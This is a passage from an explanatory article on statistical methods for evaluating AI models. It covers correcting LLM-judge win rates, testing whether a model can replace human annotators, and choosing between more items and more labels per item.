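Suppose a judge prefers X in 65% of 1,000 comparisons, and people have judged 60 pairs. The judge agreed with them on 34 of the 40 pairs where they preferred X (85%) and on 14 of the 20 where they preferred Y (70%). The plain correction gives (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.70 − 1) = 64%. But with so few human judgments, the judge's true rates of agreement could easily be 80% and 78% instead of 85% and 70%.

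Gao and colleagues therefore draw a value for each rate from the range consistent with the data, put the values into the formula, and repeat this 10,000 times. In this example, the resulting win rates would have a standard deviation of about ten points, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that people prefer X. With several judges, the method pools the draws from all of them, which reduces the error from one badly measured judge but not from a bias they share. The method can also fail when a judge is close to guessing, because the formula then divides by almost zero for some draws.

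### Can a model replace the human graders?

Some evaluators want to know whether they can dispense with human graders for a task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that gives a yes or a no. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. Then:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, compare how well that person and the model each match the remaining people.
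2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that the model is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
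5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the model matches the other annotators better than Ana does on nine of 100 items, Ana matches them better on another nine, and the two tie on 82. Each does at least as well as the other on 91% of items. With a ten-point allowance, the model wins against Ana (p ≈ 0.01) although it is no better than her. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old, so current models would probably do better.

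Passing the test is a reason to use a model in place of a worker, but the evaluator still needs a trusted sample to correct the score. The test compares the model with the people available, who may be poor graders. In the running example, a model that is 80% accurate could pass against the five workers and still give chatbot A a measured accuracy of 74%. Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can rely on the labels of a model that passes, which is too strong if the goal is an accurate score.

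### More items or more labels per item?

With money for 5,000 labels per chatbot, an evaluator can have five workers label each of 1,000 answers, or have one worker label each of 5,000. With five labels per answer, the measured gap between the two chatbots is 2.6 times its standard error. With one label per answer, the measured gap is smaller, but it is 3.4 times its standard error because there are five times as many answers. So using one label per answer is better for finding out which chatbot is ahead, even though the labels are noisier.

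Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a general version of this for two models that answer yes-or-no questions. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is the best way to identify the better model. Roughly, this is because chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Collecting three labels per item leaves a third as many items, so it helps only if it makes the measured gap between the models at least √3 (about 1.73) times as large. Three workers who are each 80% accurate make the gap 1.32 times as large, and the factor is never above 1.5, whatever the workers' accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover small budgets, but Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of values by computer, and one label per item was consistently best.

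The result assumes that graders are right more often than not, that their mistakes don't favour the worse model, and that new items cost almost nothing. In the running example, if producing each extra answer costs more than about three quarters as much as a label, three labels per answer are better than one. Writing a research-level mathematics question costs far more than that, so it makes sense to check each item in such a test several times.

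Dorner and Hardt also exclude the case where the evaluator wants a model's actual accuracy. With one label per answer, Chatbot A's measured accuracy is 74% however many answers are graded. Extra labels per answer reduce the error, but a trusted sample can remove it, so the sample is usually a better use of the money. Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels per answer on a small initial batch to find unclear instructions before the main work starts.

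The answer changes when disagreement itself is of interest. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated two models and a group of human graders, based on five real sets of labels such as judgements of toxic comments. One model matched the human graders' pattern of answers, and the other had noise mixed in. The researchers looked for the smallest number of labels that reliably showed which model was better.

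Scoring by accuracy against the majority usually worked best with one or very few labels per item, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. The main exception was a dataset with 12 possible labels, where 100 labels per item gave the clearest result. Scoring against the whole distribution of human answers usually worked best with more than ten labels per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual three to five graders are often too few to capture the range of opinion, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough.

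Both conclusions have limits. The figure of 1,000 comes from simulations in which the worse model had 30% noise mixed into its answers, so telling two closely matched models apart would take far more labels. Some of the best designs also contain very few items. For toxic comments, 1,000 labels gave the strongest evidence with 120 per comment, which covers only about eight comments, too few to represent the variety on a real website. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead, about five labels per comment worked best.

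These simulations also treated every label as if it came from a new person. In practice a strict grader is strict on every item, so many labels from one grader contain less independent information than the same number from different graders. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations while tracking who gave each label. For toxic comments, which the same people had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to compare two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. One label per comment was still best for comparing accuracy, but the best number of labels per comment for comparing distributions often rose.

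An evaluator who follows the advice to collect one label per item should therefore spread the items over many graders.
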